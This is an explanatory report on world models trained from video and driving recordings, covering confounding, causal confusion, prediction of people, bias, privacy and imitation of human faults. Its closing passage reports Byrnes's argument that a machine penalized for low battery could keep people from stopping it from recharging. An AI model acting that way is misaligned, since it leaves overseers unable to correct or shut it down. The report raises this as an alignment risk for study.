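$$P(\text{crash} \mid do(\text{no brake})) = \sum_h P(\text{crash} \mid \text{no brake}, h)\,P(h) = 0.08.$$

They differ only in the last factor. Among drivers who did not brake, a hazard was present in 0.6% of cases, because hazards make people brake. A machine that never brakes meets hazards at the full rate of 10%.

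The recordings can even make the more dangerous action look safer. Suppose braking comes too late in a tenth of the hazard cases. The 950 drivers who brake for a hazard then have 95 crashes, so the recorded crash rate with braking is 95 in 1,400, or 6.8%. A planner that compares this with the 0.5% recorded without braking will choose never to brake. But always braking would actually lead to a crash in 1% of situations, and never braking in 8%. Ten million recordings would only give the same misleading percentages more precisely, and a model that predicted every recorded frame perfectly would reproduce them.

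### When recordings are enough

Recordings are enough to answer the planner's question under two conditions, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* The first is that there is no hidden common cause, meaning that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Comparing cases with the same history then removes the effect of those influences. If the camera had shown the cyclist, the model could have learned that not braking leads to a crash 80% of the time when a cyclist is in view and never when there isn't one.

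The other condition is adequate support, which means the data must contain the actions that the planner may consider, in the situations where it may consider them. With the cyclist in view, the prediction for not braking would be based on 50 cases. If drivers braked for 99.9% of the hazards, it would be based on one case in 10,000 recordings. More data helps if the action is rare. But if drivers always braked for hazards, no recording would show a driver not braking for one, and the model would have to extrapolate from similar-looking situations.

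Yu and colleagues think both conditions can hold in fully instrumented simulators and on many tabletop robots, where the log contains all the information the controller had when it acted. The robot-arm recordings used to train V-JEPA 2 are fairly close to this case, which may help explain why 62 hours were enough for short movements.

Both conditions are hard to meet with video of people. A porter may slow down because he hears footsteps around the corner or knows that visiting hours have just begun, and the camera records neither reason. Competent people also avoid the actions whose consequences a safety engineer most wants to know, and the more reliably they respond to danger, the fewer examples the video contains of anyone failing to respond.

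Missing action labels add another difficulty. Yu and colleagues argue that when an inverse dynamics model infers the actions from video, the effect of an action is generally not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. This holds even if engineers can reset the scene and try again, because the inverse dynamics model is learned and can be wrong. A claim about what the robot's action would cause is then a claim about the whole chain of software, which can fail if, for example, a latent action code includes a passer-by's footstep.

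Some researchers try to estimate the hidden cause. In *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) train a model to infer objects' mass and friction, which no single frame shows, from the way the objects move. The model then uses this estimate to predict what would happen if someone moved or removed an object. They prove that the prediction is correct if the hidden factor accounts for every common cause and the estimate converges on its true value. This is a reasonable assumption in their setting because mass affects how objects move. But a model can't infer the presence of a cyclist outside the frame in the same way, because the only evidence is the human driver's reaction, and that evidence is missing when a machine is driving.

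Developers usually cannot confirm from the recordings that nothing is hidden. Kaddour and colleagues say that causal assumptions are in many cases untestable with the data at hand. Where the conditions may fail, Yu and colleagues recommend that developers measure the error by intervening. To do this, developers reset the scene to the same starting point, carry out different actions, and compare the results with the predictions.

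### Models that ignore the action

A world model can accept an action as input and still learn not to use it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how. Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A video generator without action input learns only the average over the actions that the behaviour policy $\pi$ chose:

$$\bar T(s' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big].$$

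Now suppose that an expert always takes the same action in the same state, $a = \pi_E(s)$, and that the environment is deterministic, so that $T^*(s,a)$ is the one state that follows. Consider a model that disregards the action it receives and always predicts the result of the expert's action:

$$\hat T(s, a) = T^*(s, \pi_E(s)).$$

The model's error is zero on the expert's recordings, because the two actions always coincide there. Neither the training loss nor a test on further recordings of the same expert can distinguish it from a model that has learned what actions do. But if two actions $a$ and $a'$ have different effects in some state, the model predicts the same outcome for both and must be wrong about at least one. If asked what happens when the trolley keeps its speed towards the woman with the phone, it would still show the trolley braking, as the generator without action input does.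 The derivation relies on poor support and does not assume a hidden cause.

Nam and colleagues tested whether real models do this. They trained five world models on simulated tasks and then changed the goal. In Push-T, the original task, a small round pusher moves a T-shaped block onto a target. In Avoid-T, the pusher must reach a corner without touching the block. Every position and movement in Avoid-T also occurs in the training data, but the combinations are rare because the recorded expert nearly always heads for the block. They also trained predictors that receive the true positions instead of a picture. The table gives the percentage of successful plans, averaged over three runs.

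| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T (reach a corner, avoid the block) | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T (lay the block on the target, turned round) | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 70.7 |
| Anti-goal (push the block away from the target) | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 81.3 |

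The fifth model, IRASim, succeeded in only 5.3% of cases on the original task, so its results on the others say little.

LeWM and SMWM have nearly the same architecture, but SMWM's training also requires the latent state to retain enough information to recover the action taken. SMWM largely maintains its success rate on Avoid-T, while LeWM's falls sharply. On the two tasks that involve pushing the block in a new way, SMWM does slightly worse than LeWM.

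LeWM's collapse seems to come largely from how it encodes unfamiliar pictures, and not only from ignoring the action. The predictor in the last column, which works from true positions instead of pictures, copies the design of LeWM's predictor and learned from the same expert behaviour, yet it solved Avoid-T every time. Contact is harder to predict even without pictures. The true-position model's one-step prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, though its Push-T error was tiny. In another simulated task, a model trained on inserting a peg planned successfully in 74% of cases when the goal was insertion, but in 17% when the goal was to pull the peg out.

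A more direct test keeps the state fixed, replaces the recorded action with each of nine others, and measures how much the model's internal prediction changes. The prediction changed less in regions where the experts had little choice of action given their goal, which fits the derivation. Nam and colleagues caution that a prediction's low sensitivity to the action does not prove that it is wrong. All their experiments took place in simulation, without people.

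Developers can train a model to rely more on its action input. In *CAER*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's predictions with and without the action during training, and give more weight to the parts of the video where the two differ. They report better physical consistency and control than with a uniform loss, but state that this difference is not an interventional quantity in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a model can respond strongly to an action but in the wrong direction, as in the braking example, where the predicted crash rate is 6.8% with braking and 0.5% without.

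### Causal confusion

Policies that copy recorded behaviour have a related problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. The first can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. When it drives the car itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the policy does not brake. The second policy has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian.

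For evidence from a realistic setting, De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study of imitation learning in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving data better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the policies drove, the one with the recent path averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the input. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on unseen recordings but scored worse in play.

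Each remedy needs something beyond the recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs. They then narrow down the subsets by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, don't need to question the expert, but they assume the experimenter can set the starting state. They demonstrated their method on two small control problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that works offline because its designers know in advance that the misleading input is the previous action. Nobody has a list of the misleading cues in hospital video. World-action models face the same risk because they also learn which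 action tends to follow a recorded history.

### Actions that become evidence

A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from an action it chose itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model that watches the expert, but isn't told beforehand where the prize is, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random but treats the pick as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

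The error lies in how the model updates its belief about the hidden fact $\theta$, here the position of the prize, after an action $a$ and an observation $o$:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents what an informed expert's choice reveals about $\theta$, so it belongs in the calculation only if the expert made the choice. When the model chooses the action, it should learn from the consequences but not from the action itself.

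The same thing can happen in a rollout of the braking example. At the start, the probability of an unseen hazard is 10%. The planner considers not braking, and a model that treats this as a driver's decision lowers the probability to 0.6%. If drivers decide afresh at each step, a second step without braking would lower it to 0.03%. The longer the imagined car goes without braking, the safer the road appears, although the model has no new information about it.

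Ortega and colleagues also ran a small simulation with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model had learned from an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time. Over three runs of twenty rounds, the version that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a bad machine twice, while the version that treated them as interventions found the best machine every time. With so few runs, the simulation can only illustrate the argument.

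Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the model act during training while an expert says what he or she would have done at each point. Recordings do not allow this, because once the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would follow. They stress that the problem would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events. The problem is slight, they say, when the observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew, because the expert's action then adds almost no evidence and the two formulas give almost the same answer. Cameras and microphones that capture what the driver saw and heard would therefore reduce the error more than additional hours of the same footage.

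### What passive data can still teach

Recordings sometimes contain natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the outcome determined the action. Suppose the brakes fail at random on one trip in a hundred, and the log marks these trips. Among 100 such trips, ten meet a hazard and eight end in a crash, so passive data gives the true crash rate without braking, 8%. The marks are essential because adding the same trips to the training set unmarked raises the crash rate without braking only from 0.47% to 0.55%. Hospital footage may contain similar natural experiments, such as a rota that assigns hurried and cautious porters to corridors by chance, but someone has to find them and establish that the assignment was random.

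In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system can learn a strategy for discovering causes from passive data, then apply it once it can act. For example, from a recording of someone flipping switches one at a time to see which lamp each controls, a system can learn the method as well as the room's wiring. Explanations in language help with this learning. They consider the result relevant to language models because the text these models train on contains many accounts of experiments.

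They do not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no problem for passive learners. They say it is an open question whether the approach works in practice without their simplifying assumptions, and they expect systems that receive some active training to develop more robust causal strategies. The argument also depends on the learner being able to experiment later. A robot can experiment with a lamp or a cup, but it can't test whether a distracted person will step aside in time without putting that person at risk.

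*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a large range of changes to that environment. The proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct such a model from the agent's decisions. The theorem assumes that the right decision depends on how the environment has changed, and that the agent's decision does not alter the factors that determine its success. The second assumption holds for a doctor making a diagnosis, since the diagnosis does not change the patient's disease, but not for a robot whose movements change where people walk.

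*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. An agent that reliably achieves a sufficiently wide range of long goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and the longer the goals, the more accurate those predictions must be. Here the agent's actions do change the environment, but the proof assumes that the agent observes its full state, so it doesn't cover cases like the unseen cyclist.

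Both theorems show what an agent must know if it already performs well. They do not show that training on recordings produces such an agent. If anything, the first supports the sceptics, because when recordings leave the relevant causal model undetermined, no method that learns from them alone can guarantee good decisions across all those changes. Success on a few familiar tasks is not enough to apply either theorem, since the conclusion depends on how wide a range of changes or goals the agent can handle.

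## What do these models learn about people?

Recordings contain much evidence about what people usually do, even where they cannot establish what an action would cause. People appear in most hospital video, and a model predicting it does better if it learns, without labels, how they walk, what they tend to do next and how they make room for one another. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, ordinary internet video implicitly contains patterns of human action and interaction, as well as physical facts, such as that objects still exist when they pass out of view.

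A small invented example shows why training favours a model that picks up such patterns. Suppose half of the people who approach a ward door turn in and the other half walk on. Of those who turn in, 90% slow down two steps earlier, compared with 10% of those who walk on. A model that disregards the slowing can only give each outcome a probability of 50%. A model that uses it can give 90% to turning in when a person slows and 90% to walking on when she doesn't. The usual loss for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its average falls from 0.69 to 0.33, although nobody told the model that slowing means anything. More generally, if $w$ stands for what the woman in the corridor intends, the best possible prediction of the next frame is

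$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_w p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, w)\,p(w \mid h_t),$$

so anything in the history $h_t$ that bears on her intention helps.

The formula does not imply that the model contains anything corresponding to $w$. At the ward door, the model can predict the turn from a learned link between slowing and turning, without any notion of wanting to visit a patient. We should therefore distinguish three abilities, listed here from most to least supported by evidence: predicting a person's next movement, predicting how several people respond to one another, and representing what a person wants or believes.

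### The next movement

Cooking is a convenient test of action prediction because one step often prepares for the next. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains about 100 hours of unscripted first-person video from 45 kitchens in four cities. Its labels describe about 90,000 actions, each with a verb and a noun, such as "open fridge". A model receives a clip that ends one second before an action starts and must predict the action.

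Assran and colleagues left V-JEPA 2 unchanged for this test and trained only a small classifier, called a probe. The probe receives the encoder's latent state for the clip and the predictor's estimate of the latent state one second later, and makes five guesses. The score is the share of cases in which the right action is among the five, calculated separately for each kind of action and then averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, scored 27.6%, although it had eight times as many parameters and was designed for this task. The probe needed labelled examples, but V-JEPA 2 had learned from unlabelled video, and its latent state already held information about what a person was about to do.

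Scores are lower on the official competition's hidden test videos. *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the winning 2026 entry, which uses the newer V-JEPA 2.1. Single versions of its probe scored up to 39.6% on the validation videos, where V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, but the final system scored 27.95% on the hidden test videos. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and the team had used the validation videos to choose between versions.

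The winning system scored 30.90% on people who do not appear in the training videos. It seems to work on unfamiliar people, but the score doesn't show that they are easier to predict, because this average may cover a different mix of actions. The fifth-placed entry scored 22.96% overall and 16.71% on the same unfamiliar people.

The systems' mistakes suggest that some of their success comes from detecting which objects are within reach and predicting that people will continue what they are doing. *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026), which describes the entry that came second with 27.91%, shows a clip with an onion in view. The system predicts "take onion" when the person is about to cut it. In a clip by a sink, Chu and colleagues' system predicts "wash plate", but the person washes a cloth. Before someone washes a sink, V-JEPA 2's predictions include "rinse sponge", which the person is already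 doing.

Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the model predicts more than one second ahead, and that they don't know how well it would do outside kitchens. *VL-JEPA* (2025), which describes a related model for video and language, reports better results than V-JEPA 2 at every interval tested when both use the smaller encoder, with 34.18% at one second.

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) reports that a network given only pedestrians' past positions at a junction predicted their final position with an average error of 0.55 metres. Training with a loss designed around safety reduced this to 0.50 metres. A model can be this accurate without understanding why people cross, because someone who is walking usually keeps walking. The average also hides larger errors. With the safety loss,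 6,033 forecasts still ended more than a metre from the true position, down from 7,521, and a metre can separate a person on the kerb from a person in the road.

Some models of human movement predict what a person will see as they move, rather than what they will do. *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (Bai, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, PEVA, which takes the person's movement as input. It was trained on Nymeria, a collection of everyday first-person video with synchronised motion capture. Each action consists of 48 numbers, three for the shift of the body and three for the rotation of each of 15 upper-body joints. The paper compares the predicted and real views using DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people, where lower scores are better. PEVA scored 0.178 one second ahead and 0.390 after 16 seconds. At two seconds, it scored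 0.193, compared with 0.202 for an earlier design.

PEVA has therefore learned how turning the head or reaching out changes the view. The user supplies the movement, so PEVA's accuracy is not evidence that it could predict which movement a person will choose. Bai and colleagues note that it does not take a task or goal as input. In their planning trials, which moved only one arm, one predicted hand moved towards a kettle but did not quite grasp it.

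### How people respond to one another

A car that pulls out can make the car behind it brake, and a model that predicts each driver separately will miss this. Waymo runs a public test of joint prediction called the Open Sim Agents Challenge. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) explains that a model receives about one second of recorded movement and a detailed map, then generates 32 rollouts of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users simulated together.

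The scoring estimates from the 32 simulations how probable the recorded behaviour was. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists the inputs as speeds and accelerations, collisions and distances between road users, and position relative to the edge of the road. A weighted average gives a realism score between 0 and 1. According to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), road users that keep their speed and direction score 0.3985 in the 2025 edition, and the recorded future, entered as if it were a prediction, scores 0.8330. Pei and colleagues' model SMART-R1 led the ranking with 0.7858 when they submitted it, about nine tenths of the way from the lower score to the higher one.

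That is weaker evidence of learned interaction than it may seem, because the score also measures other things. One stage of SMART-R1's training used the realism score itself as the reward, so part of its lead may reflect skill at this test. The results of simulators that hardly learn from people are more informative. SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, reached 0.653 in the 2024 edition. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves, first with nothing to encourage human-like behaviour and then with a small amount of human data.

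| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| SUMO, hand-written rules (2024 edition) | 0.653 |
| Self-play without human data | 0.68 |
| Self-play with a little human data | 0.725 |
| SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.8330 |

The figures come from different editions and evaluations, so small differences mean little. Even so, much of the score seems to reward what any competent driver does, such as staying on the road and not hitting anything. The agents without human data fell short mainly in speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. The other models apparently learned from recordings how fast people drive and accelerate, and how close they come to one another.

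The score doesn't measure safety either. The SMART model that learned from 52 days of human driving was more realistic than the self-play agents, yet it collided more often and completed fewer drives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses the score because it measures likeness to human behaviour, unlike alternatives that consist mostly of safety checks and thresholds. Each scene also has only one recorded future. A model can match the distances that drivers usually keep without correctly predicting what the driver behind would have done if the car in front had braked.

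*HetroD* (2026) introduces drone recordings of traffic in which scooters, motorcycles, cars and pedestrians mix. Prediction errors grew with the density and variety of the traffic, a weakness that an average score hides. Two-wheelers were generally the hardest to forecast. A leading prediction model trained on Waymo's data tended to predict that road users would move farther than they did, and it missed subtle interactions between them. Pedestrians had the smallest errors in metres, largely because they cover less ground, though their intentions can be harder to anticipate than a driver's.

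All these tests give the model tracked positions. Wu and colleagues cite Wayve's GAIA-1 as an extension of video prediction to driving. A video model of this kind has to identify people from pixels before it can predict how they will respond, so high scores on tests with tracked positions are at best indirect evidence about such models.

### What a person wants or believes

A model can correctly predict what someone will do without tracking what they believe. Suppose a video clip shows a porter leaving his trolley by the lift, and a nurse moving it to the other end of the corridor while he fetches a patient. A model that predicts he will return to the lift may have tracked his belief about where the trolley is, or it may have learned only that people go back to where they left things. To tell which, a tester needs a matching clip in which the porter watches the nurse move the trolley. His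 habits are the same in both clips and only his belief differs, so a model that tracks beliefs should change its prediction. Psychologists have long used this design with children, and language-model researchers have adapted it to written stories.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, apply the idea of a world model to such stories. Besides the physical state, their model covers what each person has observed, what each does, and mental states such as beliefs and goals. It predicts the other people's actions $\mathcal{A}^{-i}_t$ from the social state $\mathcal{S}_t$, and then the next state from everyone's actions, including the agent's own action $a^i_t$:

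$$p(\mathcal{A}^{-i}_t \mid \mathcal{S}_t), \qquad p(\mathcal{S}_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{A}^{-i}_t, a^i_t).$$

They prompt existing language models to make these predictions rather than training a network. One model rewrites a story as a structured record of who saw and did what at each moment, without being given the question. Another model receives the story and the record and answers the question.

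The record helped in 30 of 35 combinations of model and task. On ParaToMi, which uses stories in which someone may have moved an object unseen, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 83.5% to 93.2%. Across 600 questions, o1 corrected 69 mistakes and made 10 new ones. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and a model earns credit only if it answers every question about a passage correctly. o1's score rose from 41.5% to 62.3%, though the sample contained only 64 conversations. On HiToM, which asks what one person thinks another believes, the gain was one percentage point.

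The stories were the same with and without the record, so the gains suggest that the answering models often lost track of who knew what. They do not show that a model can infer beliefs from video. A story can state that someone left the room, but a video model must detect this, retain it and connect it with what the person does later. One of the five tests, MMToM-QA, also has a multimodal version, but Zhou and colleagues used only text.

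A model trained to predict video can learn about people's beliefs, because this improves its predictions whenever beliefs change what people visibly do. But such moments are uncommon, and people's habits are enough to predict most of the others, so learning about beliefs reduces the training loss only slightly. One such case is whether the woman with the phone has noticed the robot. An engineer can read Zhou and colleagues' record to see what the system has recorded about her, but a video model's latent state has no such entry. To test whether it holds the information, its developers would need recordings of people near robots, because people may behave differently around a machine than around a porter.

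### Rare behaviour, children and unrecorded places

Training minimises an average, so behaviour counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If group $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the data and the model's loss on that group is $\mathcal{L}_k$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k q_k\,\mathcal{L}_k .$$

Suppose that 99 people in 100 cross a road at 1.4 metres per second and one crosses at 0.7. If a model cannot tell from the opening frames who is slow and must predict a single speed, it minimises squared error by predicting 1.393 metres per second. After five seconds, the predicted position is 3.5 centimetres off for the usual walkers and almost 3.5 metres off for the slow one, but the average error is only about 7 centimetres.

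A model that outputs probabilities can correctly assign the slow crossing a 1% probability, but a planner that considers only the likeliest future will still plan as if the road will be clear. If something visible marks the slow person, such as a wheelchair, the model can learn a separate pattern, but it has few examples to learn from, and getting all of them wrong barely raises its total error. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Roadmap* warns that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training set.

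Even in the kitchen test, where every kind of action counts equally, the winner did worse on rare actions, scoring 21.65% on them and 27.95% overall. The organisers call an action rare if its verb or noun belongs to the least common classes, which together make up 20% of the training data.

The best-documented gap for children is in detection. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 24 leading programs that find pedestrians in images, and every one missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports the same for eight later detectors, with a miss rate averaging 20.14 percentage points higher for children. A driving system that relies on a detector for its forecasts cannot forecast the path of a child the detector missed. A world model that predicts raw video has no separate detector, but when its loss weights every part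 of the picture equally, a child contributes less to the loss than an adult because a child fills less of the picture.

Wheelchair users tend to be grouped into broader categories. *HetroD* sorts road users into vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* compares people by gender, age and skin tone. Neither set of categories can show how well a system handles somebody in a wheelchair.

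Evidence about older people comes from bicycle-hire records rather than video. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (2026) compares riders aged 65 and over with riders aged 18 to 35, using five years of records from Jersey City. The older riders stayed within a smaller area, with a typical radius of 958 metres compared with 1,189, and travelled outside the commuting peaks. The study trained a simple statistical model and a small language model on all riders, only younger riders, or only older riders. Models trained mostly on younger riders overestimated how much older riders moved, and models trained only on older riders came much closer. If video models fail in the same way, they would predict that older pedestrians finish crossing the street sooner than they do.

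Differences between places are harder to interpret. *COTTA* (2026) notes that driving-prediction models trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset from American cities, do 20–30% worse on another dataset, nuScenes. It also tests how an American-trained model transfers to Korean roads. *HetroD* reports that one leading model's error rose by 166% on an unfamiliar map but barely changed when the recording time differed. Local customs may explain part of these losses, but so may road layout, and separate datasets can also differ in their sensors and methods.

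*Beyond Features* (2025) removes some of this ambiguity by splitting a single dataset between Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California. The model trained on Stuttgart did better than the one trained on Sunnyvale, even in Sunnyvale, probably because the Sunnyvale portion was smaller. A large, varied dataset from another country can evidently be more useful than a small local one. Training on both cities gave the best results in each, so adding even a modest amount of footage from a neglected place may help. But both cities are wealthy and have similar traffic rules, so the result may not extend to streets where drivers and scooter riders constantly negotiate who goes first.

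Such gaps are hard to measure because recordings seldom identify the people in them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), an audit of models that predict which places people will visit, uses census figures instead. It calculates a model's accuracy in each district and weights it by the share of each ethnic group living there. This method requires no personal details, but it assumes that a model is equally accurate for all groups within a district, so it cannot detect differences between groups in the same district.

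### What a model of routines can reveal

The patterns that help a model predict can also reveal things about people. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system trained on video and other sensor data may infer routines at home, patterns at work, health-related behaviour, social relationships or sensitive locations, even though nobody labelled them. The kitchen test shows one way this could happen. V-JEPA 2's developers did not train it to name actions, yet a small probe could extract a person's next action from its latent state. Someone with a modest number of labelled clips could train another probe to detect an unsteady walk or when a person takes medicine. This would work only if the latent state had kept the relevant detail.

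The risk changes once a model is in operation. During training, a model mainly learns general patterns, such as how people tend to move around a kitchen. A model connected to a building's sensors can also accumulate a history of particular people. Zhang and colleagues describe a continuously updated picture of who is where and how a space is used. They conclude that privacy law should cover the profiles that systems derive from sensor data as well as the raw recordings. Deleting a video would not remove a profile already built from it.

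Models can use location records to predict where people will go from their routines alone. *Mind the Gaps* counts a forecast as correct if a model's list of 20 places includes any that the person visits in the following week. This is a lenient research standard, but such a list may be all that a stalker or an employer needs. In the Jersey City records, older riders' behaviour was far more regular than that of the young, with an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 1.82 against 4.15. Collecting more data about older people would make predictions more accurate for them, but it would also expose a group whose whereabouts are unusually easy to guess.

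### Cameras in homes and workplaces

Developers get footage of people in several ways. V-JEPA 2's footage came mostly from public internet video. Research groups recruit participants, as they did for the recordings in the 45 kitchens and Nymeria's motion capture. Companies increasingly commission recordings of ordinary life, including most of DreamDojo's video and the head-camera recordings of people at work that Dong and colleagues used. Vehicle fleets record whoever is on the street. The Waymo collection used for the simulation challenge contains about 487,000 nine-second training scenes.

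The people recorded through these routes have very different degrees of choice. A worker who wears a camera can at least know about the recording, but the camera also captures colleagues, customers and, in a home, the rest of the family. Pedestrians who pass a sensor-equipped car have not agreed to be recorded. Counts of hours and scenes don't show whether these people can have their footage deleted, who may buy it, or what happens to a model already trained on it. Some data holders restrict access on privacy grounds. *Mind the Gaps* used location records with permission from an earlier team and could not publish them.

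Consent to a stated purpose is also difficult to apply here. Someone who agrees to help a robot learn to fold laundry may not expect a later probe to examine the same recordings for signs of illness. Zhang and colleagues point out that data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires, fits world models badly because developers often don't know beforehand which details a simulator will need.

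Footage of people at work also records their skills. Zhang and colleagues argue that when companies capture how a plant runs or how a crane operator carries out a lift, knowledge passes from the workers to the firms that build the models. They ask whether workers should have a say in how their workplaces adopt such systems. They also suggest that world models could reduce surveillance, because a developer that tests its cars in simulated streets may need to film fewer real ones. The developer would still need real footage to build and check the simulator, and it would need more footage of the people whom current models predict worst.

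## Does a system that learns from people also take over their faults?

An accurate model of people's routines has to include their bad ones. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, a world model that predicts a full stop will usually be wrong, and a planner that relies on it may pull out in front of a car that keeps moving. Predicting the fault makes the system safer in this case. The system takes over the fault only if something turns the prediction that drivers will roll through into an instruction for its own driving.

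Wang and colleagues write that a prediction may acquire "action authority" at this point. The machine's behaviour then depends on where its aims come from. Its policy may copy the people in the recordings, or its planner may minimise a cost function that engineers wrote. Some researchers would give the predictor no aims.

### Copying recorded people

Imitation learning adjusts a policy until the recorded actions are as probable as possible:

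$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\text{recordings}}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid h)\big].$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the solution is the behaviour policy itself, meaning the way people acted in the data. The formula depends only on how often people took an action, not on whether it was lawful or wise.

Imitation can make a common fault universal. Suppose 60% of recorded drivers pass a certain stop sign at 6 mph and the other 40% stop. A policy that samples actions from the probabilities it has learned will roll through 60% of the time, as the drivers did. A policy that always takes the most probable action will roll through every time. A policy that learns a single speed by minimising squared error will cross at the average of 3.6 mph, so it will never stop either.

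A system that learns from people may also copy a fault without the precaution that made it tolerable. For example, a driver who rolls through a stop sign has usually glanced along the other road first. The recordings show the car rolling through, but the cameras may not have captured what the driver saw. A policy or world-action model trained on these recordings can then learn to roll through without checking the other road.

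Developers have good reasons to train systems to imitate people. Footage of hospital porters shows how they make room for a distracted visitor, which nobody has fully written down. Recordings of good drivers show when they break rules for good reasons, for instance by crossing a double line to get around a fallen tree. Without imitation, a developer has to supply this knowledge some other way. But the training loss does not distinguish between considerate habits and equally common careless ones.

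### Minimising a stated cost

LeCun's 2022 proposal takes the machine's aims out of the recordings. A separate cost module scores the states that the world model predicts. In slides from a talk that year, LeCun (2022) divides the module into an intrinsic cost (IC), which is hard-wired and never changes, and a trainable cost (TC), which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic one. The planner then solves

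$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

In such a system, the cost function heavily penalizes rolling through a stop sign if the engineers designed it to, however many drivers do it. An inspector also knows where to look for the system's aims. LeCun has since used the word "guardrails" for fixed terms in the cost function that keep the machine from harming people. The slides add a shortcut that trains a faster policy on the planner's best action sequences. That policy imitates the planner instead of people, so it inherits any mistake in the cost function.

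The difficulty is deciding what to write in the intrinsic cost module. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI, collected everything LeCun's paper says about the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests terms for low battery, dangerous heat and curiosity, as well as social terms that make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant, but he gives no code for any of them.

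Byrnes first argues that some of these terms work against human control. A capable enough machine that is penalized for low charge can reduce the penalty by making sure nobody can stop it from recharging. He thinks removing the battery term would not solve the problem, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, including harmless ones such as designing a better solar cell.

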